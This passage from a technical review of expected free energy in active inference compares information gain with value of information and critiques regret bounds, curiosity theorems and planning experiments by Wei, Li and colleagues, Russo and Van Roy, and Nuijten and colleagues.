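In the four-option example, the value of information is zero because the agent chooses only once. If the agent could also guess the condition after its choice, and earn R for being right, TEST would raise its chance of a correct guess from 50% to 90%. The information would then be worth 0.4R. The information gain is 0.368 nats whatever R is, so at τ = 1 it matches the value of the information only when R is 0.92.

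If R is 0, the information is worth nothing, but the agent still chooses TEST over STEADY and loses 0.275 in expected reward. If R is 10, the information is worth 4, but the agent values it at 0.368 and picks SURE. That earns 0.549 more on the first choice but 4 less on the guess.

Setting τ to 1.09R gives the correct value only for TEST. The table shows the τ that would give the correct value for other observations.

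| Observation | Expected information gain | Value for the guess | τ at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that is right 55% of the time | 0.005 | 0.05R | 10R |
| A test that is right 75% of the time | 0.131 | 0.25R | 1.9R |
| TEST | 0.368 | 0.4R | 1.09R |
| A test that is always right | 0.693 | 0.5R | 0.72R |
| A second TEST, after one result | 0.146 | 0 | 0 |

For weak tests, the value is proportional to the test's advantage over chance, while the information gain is proportional to the square of that advantage. An agent with τ tuned to TEST would therefore undervalue a weak test by a factor of about nine.

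The last row shows the opposite error. A second result that matches the first doesn't change the agent's guess, and one that conflicts returns the odds to even, so the original guess is still as good as the other. The second TEST therefore has no value on its own, but two more TESTs together would raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.9 to 0.972. An agent that looked one observation ahead and counted only the value of information would stop after the first TEST, whereas one that also valued information gain might continue. Probably the best practical argument for an information term is that it can stand in for later benefits that a short-sighted planner misses.

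### Wei's regret bounds

Wei makes a version of this argument precise. He takes expected free energy as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising it instead of planning optimally. The agent acts in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where its actions change a hidden state that it observes only indirectly. It already knows the probabilities that govern the process.

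The first step is to rewrite expected free energy as the reward in a process whose states are the agent's beliefs. For a belief b and an action a, the reward is

expected log preference of the next outcome + information gain(b, a)

The next belief is the agent's current prediction of the next state, without any update from the outcome. Planning is therefore **open-loop**, meaning that the agent plans as if it would never react to what it observes. A **closed-loop** planner anticipates how it will update its beliefs.

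Wei then compares three agents that all update their beliefs when they act and differ only in how they plan. In the guessing game, a closed-loop planner expects 0.9R from the guess after TEST. A naive open-loop planner expects 0.5R, because it plans as if the result would not change its belief. An agent minimising expected free energy also expects 0.5R but adds the information gain, 0.368 at τ = 1, which partly or wholly makes up for the 0.4R shortfall.

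The next step is to limit how much can be missing. An observation moves the belief by some amount, and the expected reward of an action cannot change by more than that amount times the largest possible reward, R_max. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the movement by the square root of twice the KL divergence. For a single decision, this gives

value of information ≤ R_max × √(2 × expected information gain)

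The bound for TEST is 0.858R, about twice the true value of 0.4R. If the reward is instead R/2 for a right guess and −R/2 for a wrong one, the value of information is still 0.4R, but R_max is halved and the bound falls to 0.429R. For a long problem with discount factor γ, Wei replaces R_max with R_max/(1 − γ) to bound the advantage of closed-loop belief updates.

The last step adds up these losses. An agent's regret is the discounted reward it loses compared with the optimal closed-loop planner:

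regret of the naive agent ≤ d/(1 − γ) + (k + 1) γ R_max g/(1 − γ)²

regret with expected free energy ≤ the same − (k + 1) g/(1 − γ)

Here g is the average information gain per step under the optimal policy, and k is the upper limit on how much more often the agent encounters any combination of belief and action than the optimal planner does. d measures how poor the optimal planner's actions are according to the agent's own values. The information bonus lowers the bound, and Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates optimal planning through its information term.

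The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem supports it only weakly. A smaller upper bound on regret does not imply smaller regret, and the bound usually shrinks only slightly. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 3, the information part of the bound falls by about 3.7%. Wei also assumes that d is no larger for the agent with the bonus than for the naive agent, which is close to assuming part of the conclusion.

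The most restrictive assumption is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. Wei needs it to replace the square root with the information gain itself, because √(2x) is at most x only when x is 2 or more. No option in the four-option example can satisfy it, since even a test that fully reveals which of two conditions holds provides only 0.693 nats. If the unknown stays fixed, gaining 2 nats at each of ten steps requires at least e²⁰ possibilities, about 485 million. The assumption therefore suits problems where the hidden state keeps changing in ways the agent can't predict. Wei says many real problems are easier because the uncertainty soon disappears and the three agents then behave much alike, but the theorem does not cover those problems.

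Wei also assumes that rewards outweigh information, meaning that under the optimal policy, an observation raises expected reward by at least as much as it lowers the information still to be gained. A designer rarely knows the optimal policy in advance, so Wei suggests making the differences in reward large, which amounts to lowering τ. But the improvement in the bound, measured in the original units of reward, is proportional to τ, so lowering τ to make the assumption safer also reduces the guaranteed benefit.

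The proof also relies on an unstated condition, that γR_max/(1 − γ) is at least 2. Ordinary discount factors easily satisfy this, but without it the second bound can be negative. Suppose there are ten equally preferred outcomes, γ is 0.2, and every action reveals a freshly drawn state. All policies then earn the same reward, so their regret is zero, but the theorem puts it below −2.44.

Wei's paper is more persuasive on why an information bonus can distract an agent. The bonus for TEST is larger for an agent that knows nothing about the condition (0.368 nats) than for one that is 90% sure (0.146 nats), but the ignorant agent expects less reward from guessing (0.5R rather than 0.9R). Work on *active sensing* avoids this conflict by rewarding low entropy after the observation, which gives TEST a higher score for the better-informed agent (−0.179) than for the ignorant one (−0.325). Wei also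 warns that a closed-loop planner, such as sophisticated inference, already counts the 0.4R gain in expected reward, so an information bonus comes on top of the full value.

### Sufficient curiosity

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study agents that have to learn an unknown by choosing one measurement at a time. Their agent picks the query x with the highest score:

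score = β × expected information gain − E[h(y)]

Here y is the result, h(y) is the agent's estimate of how far y falls short of what the agent wants, and β is called the curiosity coefficient. In a companion paper, *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule from expected free energy by making preferences proportional to exp(−h/β), so β is the preference temperature.

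The first theorem is about learning. Let w be the total probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses. The theorem has three conditions:

- The prior has finite entropy H₀.
- The wrong hypotheses predict, on average, a cost that exceeds the cost under the true hypothesis by at least A.
- At every step, β is at least the smallest ratio of expected cost to expected information gain among the queries. This is the *sufficient curiosity* condition.

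The expected value of w then falls to ε or below within β_max H₀/(Aε) steps, where β_max is the largest β used. Sufficient curiosity guarantees that some query has a score of zero or more, so the expected cost of the chosen query is at most β times its information gain. The agent can gain at most H₀ in total, so its total expected cost is at most β_max H₀. By the second condition, an agent that kept believing wrong hypotheses would keep expecting extra cost and eventually exceed this bound, so w has to shrink.

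In the running example, suppose a loss has a cost of 1.099, a win has no cost, and SURE is left out. TEST has an expected cost of 0.549 and a gain of 0.368, so β must be at least 1.49. This is the temperature at which TEST overtook SURE, because the condition is in effect that TEST does at least as well as an option with no cost and no information.

However, the condition has to hold at every step, and the threshold changes. Suppose β is 1.5 and the agent loses on its first TEST. It now expects to lose again with probability 0.82 and to gain only 0.146 nats of information, so the threshold rises to 6.2. The agent switches to STEADY and never tests again, although there is still a 10% chance that the condition is A. Even after two wins on TEST, the threshold is 5.8. Li and colleagues recommend raising β when the expected information gain is small and, elsewhere, lowering it over time. In this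 example, only the first recommendation is compatible with the theorem.

TEST is equally informative whether A or B is true, but it satisfies the second condition only if A is true. In that case B predicts more losses, whereas if B is true, the wrong hypothesis predicts fewer. When the agent has no costs, A is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though such an agent only gathers information.

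The limit on total information also needs a correction. An agent expects its entropy to fall by the information it gains, but that expectation is an average under its own beliefs. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 and B is true, a TEST will on average raise its entropy from 0.325 to 0.630. Dividing the required number of steps by the prior probability of the truth repairs the proof. An agent that initially gives the truth a probability of 0.1 may need ten times as many steps as the theorem states.

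The second theorem is about regret. The unknown is now a function with a Gaussian-process prior, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions, and the agent wants inputs with good outputs. With high probability, the total regret after T steps is at most

β_max ρ + L(√ζ + √(2/π)) √(cTρ) + ΣB_t

where ρ is the most information that T measurements could provide, L limits how fast the regret changes with the outcome, ζ grows with the required confidence, and c depends on the noise. B_t is the largest gap between the true regret and the agent's estimate h at step t.

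An agent has "no regret" if its average regret per step goes to zero, so all three terms must grow more slowly than T. The heuristic-error sum ΣB_t grows that slowly only if the agent's estimate of regret becomes accurate. A constant error of 0.1 per step adds 100 to the bound over 1,000 steps, and making the agent more curious does not remove it.

Noise also causes a problem in the first term. In one of the paper's own tests, measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and h is the distance between the result and the best achievable value, so the expected cost is at least 0.04 even at the best input. Sufficient curiosity requires β times the information gain to cover that cost at every step, so β_max ρ is at least 0.04T. The bound then grows in proportion to T and can't establish no regret. The second term has a related flaw because the proof leaves measurement noise out of the spread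 of predicted results.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In the test with noise of 0.05, Li and colleagues tried β from 0.3 to 6. Among the values that gave sufficient curiosity, smaller ones led to less regret. Larger or longer-lasting errors in h increased regret. But they calculated h from the true best value, which a real optimiser would not know. In a second test, an agent had to identify one of six hidden states using four actions, only one of which was really informative. It learned reliably only when β was high enough. These tests used five runs per setting.

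Wei claims the first regret bound for active inference agents in reward-seeking tasks. Two years later, in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li and colleagues claim the first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimise expected free energy. Both claims can be true only if we read the later one narrowly. Wei's agent plans in a changing world that it already understands, while the agent in *Curiosity is Knowledge* learns about something that its queries do not change. Neither result covers an agent that must learn how a changing world works while acting in it.

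### A ratio instead of a price

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, avoid choosing an exchange rate. Their method, information-directed sampling, is for repeated choices among options whose average rewards are uncertain. At each step, it picks the probabilities of the options that minimise

(expected regret)² / expected information gain about which option is best

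Regret here is the expected loss compared with always taking the best option. Doubling every reward multiplies all the ratios by four, which leaves the choice unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the designer counts in dollars or cents.

The method also ignores information that could not affect the choice. When SURE is available, the agent already knows it is the best option, so it takes SURE and doesn't try to learn the condition. Without SURE, TEST is best in A and STEADY is best in B, so knowing the condition would help the agent choose. Counting a win as 1, the expected regret is 0.325 for TEST and 0.075 for STEADY. The ratio is lowest, at 0.204, when the agent takes TEST 30% of the time and STEADY 70%. An agent minimising expected free energy would take whichever of the two scored better, which depends on τ.

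The regret bound follows in a few lines. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret at each step is at most √(Γ × information gain). The information gained about the best option adds up to no more than the entropy of the agent's initial belief about it, H. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

expected total regret ≤ √(Γ H T)

In the example without SURE, the ratio stays below 0.24 for every belief. If the condition stays the same for 100 rounds, the expected regret is therefore at most 4.1 wins, compared with 7.5 for always taking STEADY. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses the same ratio to bound regret even when an adversary chooses the losses.

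Russo and Van Roy also explain why they measure information instead of calculating the value of the next observation. The *knowledge gradient* method calculates that value, and they show that it can choose an inferior option forever. The second TEST in the guessing game illustrates how. Each observation may be worthless on its own, so the agent never collects the several observations that would together change its decision.

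Information-directed sampling does not account for how many choices remain. With one choice left, it would still take TEST 30% of the time and lose 0.075 wins on average for information it could not use. This hardly matters in the long problems Russo and Van Roy designed it for, but for a short problem, someone would still have to work out what the information is worth.

### Pragmatic curiosity in practice

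The experiments in *Pragmatic Curiosity* test several of these methods against one another. In the first set, an agent takes eight sensor readings of a chemical plume, choosing each location from a grid of 400, and must then make a decision. The score of a location is

β × expected information gain + expected reduction in Bayes risk

The Bayes risk is the expected loss from the best decision available under current beliefs, so the second term is the value of information for one reading. Setting β to zero leaves only this value, while the information gain dominates when β is very large.

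In the source-location task, the agent sends a response team to a leak, and its prior favours the wrong area. In the weighted-dispatch task, errors near sensitive sites incur a larger loss. In the leak-repair task, the agent chooses two of six suspected leaks to fix. The real leaks are faint, and missing one incurs a large loss. The table shows the Bayes risk (lower is better), averaged over the eight readings and across 20 runs.

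| Method | Source location | Weighted dispatch | Leak repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information only | 0.0118 | 0.0357 | 15.57 |
| Information gain only | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 24.54 |
| Both, with β = 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 14.85 |
| Both, with adaptive β | 0.0072 | 0.0360 | 16.42 |
| Ratio of squared risk to information | 0.0120 | 0.0370 | 22.17 |
| Random | 0.0245 | 0.0522 | 35.03 |

Combining the two terms clearly helped in the source-location task, where the adaptive version had 39% less risk than value of information alone. The two methods did not differ significantly in the other two tasks. The ratio method is not quite a test of Russo and Van Roy's idea, because it measures information about the entire hidden state rather than about the best decision, and it doesn't randomise.

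The best fixed β was 0.1, 0 and 5 in the three tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different role that uncertainty plays in each decision, but much of the variation may come from the units of the loss. In the source-location task, the loss cannot exceed 1, so a β of 5 outweighs it and gives exactly the same results as information gain alone. In the leak-repair task, missing a single real leak incurs a loss of 170 or 180, so a β of 5 values a nat of information at about 3% of that loss. Relative to the possible losses, information was worth more in the source-location task, where the best β was 10% of the maximum loss.

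The adaptive β partly corrects for units. It is based on the ratio of expected regret to information gain among the candidate queries, usually the 75th percentile, multiplied by the share of the initial uncertainty that remains. In a sensitivity test, 12 of 27 adaptive settings came within 5% of the best adaptive setting for their task, compared with 3 of 15 fixed settings. This comparison favors the adaptive method because the fixed values ranged from 0 to 10, while the adaptive settings covered a much narrower range. The adaptive method also still requires choosing a multiplier, which Li and colleagues set to 4 for leak repair and 1 for the other tasks.

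A second set of experiments rewarded the agent for finding varied targets. In one, the agent had 50 assays to find active drug molecules among 1,040 candidates, starting with examples from a single chemical family. It found active molecules in 9.75 new families on average, compared with 2.00 for a greedy search and 7.95 for the ratio method. The ratio method found more active molecules overall, 21.3 against the agent's 15.0, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the paper's main measure. These experiments measured information as the fall in the total variance of the predictions, so β was no longer the reward per nat, and a value tuned here would not carry over to the plume tasks.

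In the third set, the agent did not know the preferences either and had to learn them by asking which of two results was better. One task was to place energy sources in a simulated power grid. An agent that followed only its current estimate of the preferences had a final score of −1.95, and one that sought only information scored −1.83, both worse than random choice at −1.25. When the agent followed its estimate and also sought information about the preferences, it scored 5.92. Seeking information about the grid as well, with the same weight, gave 5.86. These last two scores are much higher than the others, but the corrected p-value against random choice is 0.25. That is the lowest value the test can give with five runs, so Li and colleagues may have applied it to five runs rather than the 20 they report. In the other two tasks, designing a car for safety and producing penicillin, neither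 kind of information made a significant difference.

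## Planning with expected free energy: choices and test results

An agent that makes a single choice can compute the expected free energy of each option and pick the option with the lowest value. If the agent acts over several steps, its designer also has to decide how far ahead it looks, whether its plans can depend on what it observes along the way, and how to add up information from different steps. These decisions can affect behaviour as much as the choice of objective does.

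### Why it is not a reward on states

Most planning methods, including those that use the Bellman equation, assume a fixed reward for each combination of state and action. Such rewards can't represent information gain. The gain from TEST shrinks with each matching result because the belief changes, even though the state and action stay the same.

A designer can instead attach the reward to beliefs, as Wei did. But even two conditions allow infinitely many beliefs, and the planner has to work out how each possible outcome would change those beliefs. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) explain in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that this is why planners for expected free energy long had to search over action sequences.

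### Fixed plans and plans that react

The simplest planners are open-loop. The game in which the agent picks an option and then guesses the condition shows what they leave out. Suppose that SURE is unavailable, and that the agent learns whether its guess was right and prefers a right guess to a wrong one exactly as much as it prefers a win to a loss. The table gives the total expected free energy of two plans, each scored in three ways.

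| Scoring method | TEST, then guess | STEADY, then guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess, information added up step by step | 0.613 | 0.706 |
| Fixed guess, information counted once | 0.981 | 0.706 |
| Guess depends on the result | 0.541 | 0.706 |

Adding up the information gain step by step counts 0.368 nats for TEST and 0.693 for the guess, although there are only 0.693 nats in total to learn about the condition. If the information is counted only once, TEST scores worse than STEADY, because the guess will reveal the condition anyway and a fixed guess is no more likely to be right after a test. If the guess can depend on the test result, its expected cost falls from 0.837 to 0.398, and TEST is worth taking. So in this example, an open-loop planner makes the right choice only if it counts some information twice.

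*Sophisticated inference*, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2020, plans for reactions by searching a tree of future beliefs:

G(belief, action) = risk term + ambiguity + average G of the next action under the updated belief

The average covers the outcomes that might follow and the actions the agent might then take. Each later step starts from an updated belief, so information about a fixed hidden state counts only once.

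The table's score of 0.541 for TEST assumes that the agent will make the better guess. In the published recursion, the agent expects to choose each next action with probability proportional to exp(−G), so it expects to guess against the evidence 29% of the time. TEST then scores 0.799, which is worse than STEADY. Multiplying G by a large number before computing the probabilities removes the problem. Friston and colleagues note that as this number approaches infinity, sophisticated inference becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, an older method that plans over beliefs and accepts any reward.

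The tree grows so quickly that a maze with 64 locations and five actions has about ten billion four-step paths. Friston and colleagues drop any branch whose action or outcome has a probability below 1/16, which usually leaves several hundred paths. This works well when the agent is fairly sure what its actions will do, but the plan leaves out whatever would follow an outcome with a 5% chance, however bad.

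In their simulations, the planning horizon determined whether a simulated rat reached its target, the centre of a maze in which some locations gave mild shocks. When the rat planned three steps ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier close to the target. With four steps, it first moved away from the target and then reached it by the shortest path. This rat knew the maze and its objective had no information term, so the difference came from the horizon alone.

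In a T-shaped maze with a cue, two simulated rats, one planning one step ahead and the other two, both visited the cue for its information. When the researchers made the cue's location slightly unpleasant, the one-step rat never left the start, while the two-step rat still went to the cue. These are single, deterministic simulations, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it matters.

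### Planning as one inference problem

Variational planning avoids the tree by fitting a single joint distribution over future states, outcomes and actions. The agent fits it by minimising free energy, and epistemic priors supply the information terms. The agent then uses this distribution to work out how probable each action should be in each state it might reach. The planning is closed-loop as long as the distribution lets actions depend on states.

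Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show that the objective also needs a correction for optimism, because otherwise the agent may plan as if chance events will go its way. If the agent's predictions follow its model, each step then costs

−ln C(o) − H(s'|s, a) + 2 H(o|s, θ) − H(o|s)

where a is the action, s' is the next state and θ stands for the unknown parameters.

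The last two terms are ambiguity minus novelty, the combination that counted the information from the coin of unknown weighting twice. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, argues that this is not double counting, because one unit comes from the ambiguity prior and the other from the novelty prior. However, the agent compares only totals, so the source of each unit does not affect its choice.

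The term −H(s'|s, a) rewards transitions that are hard to predict. Part of that entropy comes from dynamics the agent could learn, and the rest is noise. Unless the noise is the same everywhere, the noisy-television problem returns.

One of Waldeck's experiments separates the two parts. The agent can take a gamble that succeeds half the time or go through unmapped doors to a safe route. With the full objective, it took the safe route in all 300 episodes, while a planner without information terms always gambled and reached the goal 146 times. But with the full objective, the agent also went through the doors when Waldeck prevented it from learning anything there. Without the transition-entropy term, the agent no longer reached the goal when it couldn't learn, and still took the safe route in 298 of 300 episodes when it could. The term is better left out, at least in this task.

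Another of Waldeck's mazes has a short route through fog, where the agent can't tell where it is, and a longer clear route. The agent had to learn which cells were foggy. It reached the goal in 95.8 of 100 episodes on average, against 81.4 for the planner without information terms. When Waldeck removed the reward for learning but kept the penalty on ambiguity, the agent spent all 500 episodes bumping into the wall beside the start, because every cell it hadn't visited looked as ambiguous as possible. Minimising ambiguity, which is sometimes described as a form of curiosity, kept the agent from exploring in this case.

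Waldeck says the method helps only if the agent can survive exploring, the unknown region is small enough for the agent to learn, and knowing the model changes the best route.

### Adding up information along a plan

These variational planners also keep the belief about the parameters fixed while they evaluate a plan, so they count the same information gain for every toss of the coin of unknown weighting. For ten tosses, they compute a total gain of 3.68 nats, although the agent can never learn more than 0.693 nats about the weighting. For two tosses, they compute 0.736 nats, while the correct total is 0.514.

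This simplification is deliberate. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues hold the belief fixed so that they can add up the novelty of each step. Waldeck gives every step its own copy of the parameters, which keeps the formulas exact enough to solve quickly. Replanning reduces the resulting error, because the agent updates its real belief after each observation and plans again from there. However, within each plan the agent still overvalues staying in one unfamiliar place compared with visiting several. Nuijten and de Vries expect that an agent would explore more efficiently with a measure taken jointly over the whole path, but they have not tested one.

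Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, turns the information term into a constraint. The agent must expect to gain at least as much information as the entropy of its preference distribution, and it has no drive to seek more once its plan meets that requirement. With a preference of 0.75 for a win, the threshold is 0.562 nats. TEST provides less than this, but a test that is always right would provide enough. This approach requires choosing a threshold instead of a weight, and it is not obvious why the amount an agent needs to know should depend on how spread out its preferences are.

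### Tests with a hidden goal

In June 2026, Nuijten and colleagues tested epistemic priors on three tasks. The simplest was a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that shows which arm. In all 200 episodes, their planner visited the cue and found the reward, as did sophisticated inference and open-loop planning with expected free energy. Two variational planners without information terms never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes.

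In their Reactivity Maze, the agent moves around a ring of five locations, and a cue reveals which of two is the goal. After visiting the cue, the agent lands at a random place on the ring, so it must also react to where it lands. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ending elsewhere on the ring usually loses 1, but the agent can lower a setting that makes its moves likely to end in a safe exit worth 0.33.

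In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) repeated the test in July. They added a planner that kept the information terms but could not make its planned actions depend on future states.

| Planner | Right goal, June | Visited cue, June | Right goal, July | Visited cue, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, with information terms | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
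| Sophisticated inference | 94% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Open-loop expected free energy | 61% | 66% | 12% | 55% |
| Variational, with information terms, no reactions | not tested | not tested | 1% | 100% |
| Variational, reward only | 17% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

The planner without reactions always collected the information but almost never used it successfully. Although it replanned after every real observation, it could not account for this later adaptation when choosing its early moves. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from planning for reactions, not from tree search in particular. The results support this, since the variational planner does as well without a tree.

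The result for open-loop planning is less stable. It dropped from 61% to 12% between the two papers, even though the built-in penalty for visiting the cue was slightly smaller in July, which should have helped if anything. The difference therefore probably comes from the planner's settings, and neither figure reliably measures open-loop planning in general.

The third task in June was DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine cells around it. The planner succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes both with and without the information terms. It took 30.7 steps on average with them and 27.3 without. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the key and the door come into view as the agent moves about, so seeking information for its own sake adds nothing.

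Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues ran larger tests, with 1,000 episodes on each of three tasks:

- In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice with hidden holes and can switch on a more accurate scanner. The full planner succeeded in 95.9% of episodes, against 54.5% for the best planner without terms for ambiguity or novelty.
- In RockSample, the agent can check from a distance whether rocks are good before collecting them. The full planner retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks and earned 4.01 on average. All the others went straight to the exit and earned 1.00.
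- In Wumpus World, the agent has to find gold while avoiding a pit and a monster, with only vague signs of where they are. The full planner succeeded in 40.7% of episodes, against 24.0% for the next best.

An earlier planner with the ambiguity term but no novelty term did just as well in Frozen Lake, at 95.6%. The scanner there stays on, so scanning makes all later observations less ambiguous. In RockSample, a check gives a single reading, which is useful only for what it reveals about the rock. The earlier planner never checked a rock. In Wumpus World, it succeeded in only 5.0% of episodes.

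These ablations show that an information term helps the planners tested, but the reward-only planners are weak baselines. In the June version of the Reactivity Maze, planned actions could depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue had shown, so a reward-only planner gained nothing by visiting the cue. In the July version, planned actions could depend on which goal was correct, even if the plan didn't include a visit to the cue. A reward-only planner could therefore plan as if it would know the correct goal without visiting the cue. This fits its behaviour, since it never took the safe exit and chose the correct goal about half the time. Q-MDP, one of the methods Kouw compares against, has a similar flaw because it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step.

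A planner that maximises expected reward over beliefs has neither problem. It would visit the cue in the Reactivity Maze because that leads to the maximum reward. Smith and Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 for planners of this kind, which check a rock because the reading may change whether they collect it. Nuijten and colleagues claim that epistemic priors are necessary for seeking information, but this therefore holds only among the variational planners they compared.

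### Learning a world model from scratch

In all these tests, the agent already knew at least the structure of its world. In 2020, Tschantz and colleagues combined a learned model, continuous actions and an information term, using the free energy of the expected future. In November 2026, Nuijten and de Vries combined the same three elements using the full planning objective of Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues.

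Their agent starts without any data and learns both how its world changes and how observations arise. A neural network turns the current state and action into a list of features φ, and the model predicts the change in state as a weighted sum of those features, plus Gaussian noise. The agent treats only the final weights as uncertain, which is called a *Bayesian last layer* and gives a simple formula:

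information gain about the dynamics = (d/2) ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

Here d is the number of state dimensions, and S is a matrix that shrinks in the directions the data cover. For d = 1 this is the formula ½ ln(1 + v/r) for a Gaussian measurement, where φᵀSφ is v/r, the ratio of uncertainty to noise. A second network handles observations in a similar way.

At every step, the agent improves a 40-step plan by gradient descent through the model and carries out the first action. It retrains the model every 100 steps. The plan includes reactions to the predicted state, but the belief about the model's weights stays fixed during planning, so the agent doesn't anticipate what it will learn.

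The four tasks were swinging a pendulum upright, driving a weak car up a hill, raising the tip of a two-link arm (the acrobot), and swinging up a pole on a cart. Each starts at rest at the bottom, and the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, where it is about 7 nats higher per step. Every method had 10 episodes of 300 to 500 steps, with 10 random seeds.

The *preference-only* agent has the same model and planner but no information terms. PETS plans by sampling action sequences and evaluating them with an ensemble of learned networks. One version adds a bonus for disagreement within the ensemble, using the bonus weight that worked best on each task. MBPO trains a policy on short simulated runs of a learned model, and SAC trains one on real experience alone. The table shows the average share of the tenth episode that each method spent in the goal region.

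| Task | Expected free energy | Preference only | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Acrobot | 0.21 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cart-pole | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The preference-only agent did worse than random actions on three tasks. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan it can simulate has the same reward, so gradient descent cannot improve the plan and the agent stays near its start. By the tenth episode it had visited 0.2% of a grid over the acrobot's states, compared with 17% for the full agent. The two agents differ only in the information terms, so this is strong evidence that those terms matter here.

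The cart-pole doesn't require curiosity because the pole is light. Random actions swing it through the upright position in half of all episodes, so even an agent that isn't looking for information soon observes the goal. The information terms also made no clear difference when Nuijten and de Vries used rewards that increase towards the goal. With these rewards, the full agent succeeded with all 10 seeds on the pendulum and 9 of 10 on the cart-pole, while the preference-only agent succeeded with all 10 on both.

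The mountain car task also doesn't distinguish the methods, but for a different reason. The standard version ends when the car reaches the goal, but here the episode continued, and a car that passes the hilltop stays beyond it unless it drives back. A car taking random actions therefore spent 32% of its time in the goal region. The full agent's share fell from 66% in the second episode to 38% in the tenth, because it learned to aim for the most preferred point, which is on the slope below the hilltop.

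Nuijten and de Vries originally planned to count successes. After the runs, they switched to measuring time in the goal region because random actions usually counted as a success on the acrobot. This choice affects the comparison with PETS and its bonus. When successes are counted, the full agent's lead is significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot, where the counts are 20 of 20 and 18 of 20.

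Some of the lead over PETS must also come from the model and the planner rather than the difference between the two kinds of curiosity. On the cart-pole, the preference-only agent scored 0.89 and plain PETS scored 0.42, although neither has an information term. PETS looked only 25 steps ahead and retrained once per episode. Putting the disagreement bonus into the new agent's planner would be a fairer test of whether information gain is a better signal than disagreement.

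Nuijten and de Vries say their agent has no exploration weight, but they acknowledge that the preference temperature τ serves the same purpose. They varied τ on three tasks, leaving out the acrobot, with six seeds per task. Every seed succeeded for τ from 0.1 to 1. At τ = 10, only four of the six seeds succeeded on the pendulum and two on the cart-pole, because the others kept exploring instead of holding the goal. For PETS, by contrast, the best bonus weight ranged from 0 on the cart-pole to 10 on the pendulum.

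A wide range of temperatures probably works because the reward is sparse. Until the agent can plan to reach the goal, all plans have the same reward, so it chooses between them by their information terms, however small those are. Once it can, the goal's 7 nats per step far exceed the information terms, which add about 0.03 nats per step by the tenth episode. If the reward varied everywhere, the agent would have to trade reward against information throughout, and the temperature might need more careful tuning.

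Nuijten and de Vries call the results a proof of concept. They gave the agent the reward function, so it had to learn how to reach preferred observations but not which ones to prefer. The observations had at most six dimensions. Information gain grows with the number of dimensions while the preference does not, so they expect larger problems to need a different scale. An observation that contradicts the model does not change it until the next retraining, up to 100 steps later.

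The agent and every other method failed completely with all six seeds on a cart-pole with walls close to the cart. The model assumes smooth motion and equal noise everywhere, so it can't represent a collision. Steps with collisions made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in the cart's predicted velocity. The information terms help little with this kind of error because they measure uncertainty about the last layer's weights, not whether the model has the right form.
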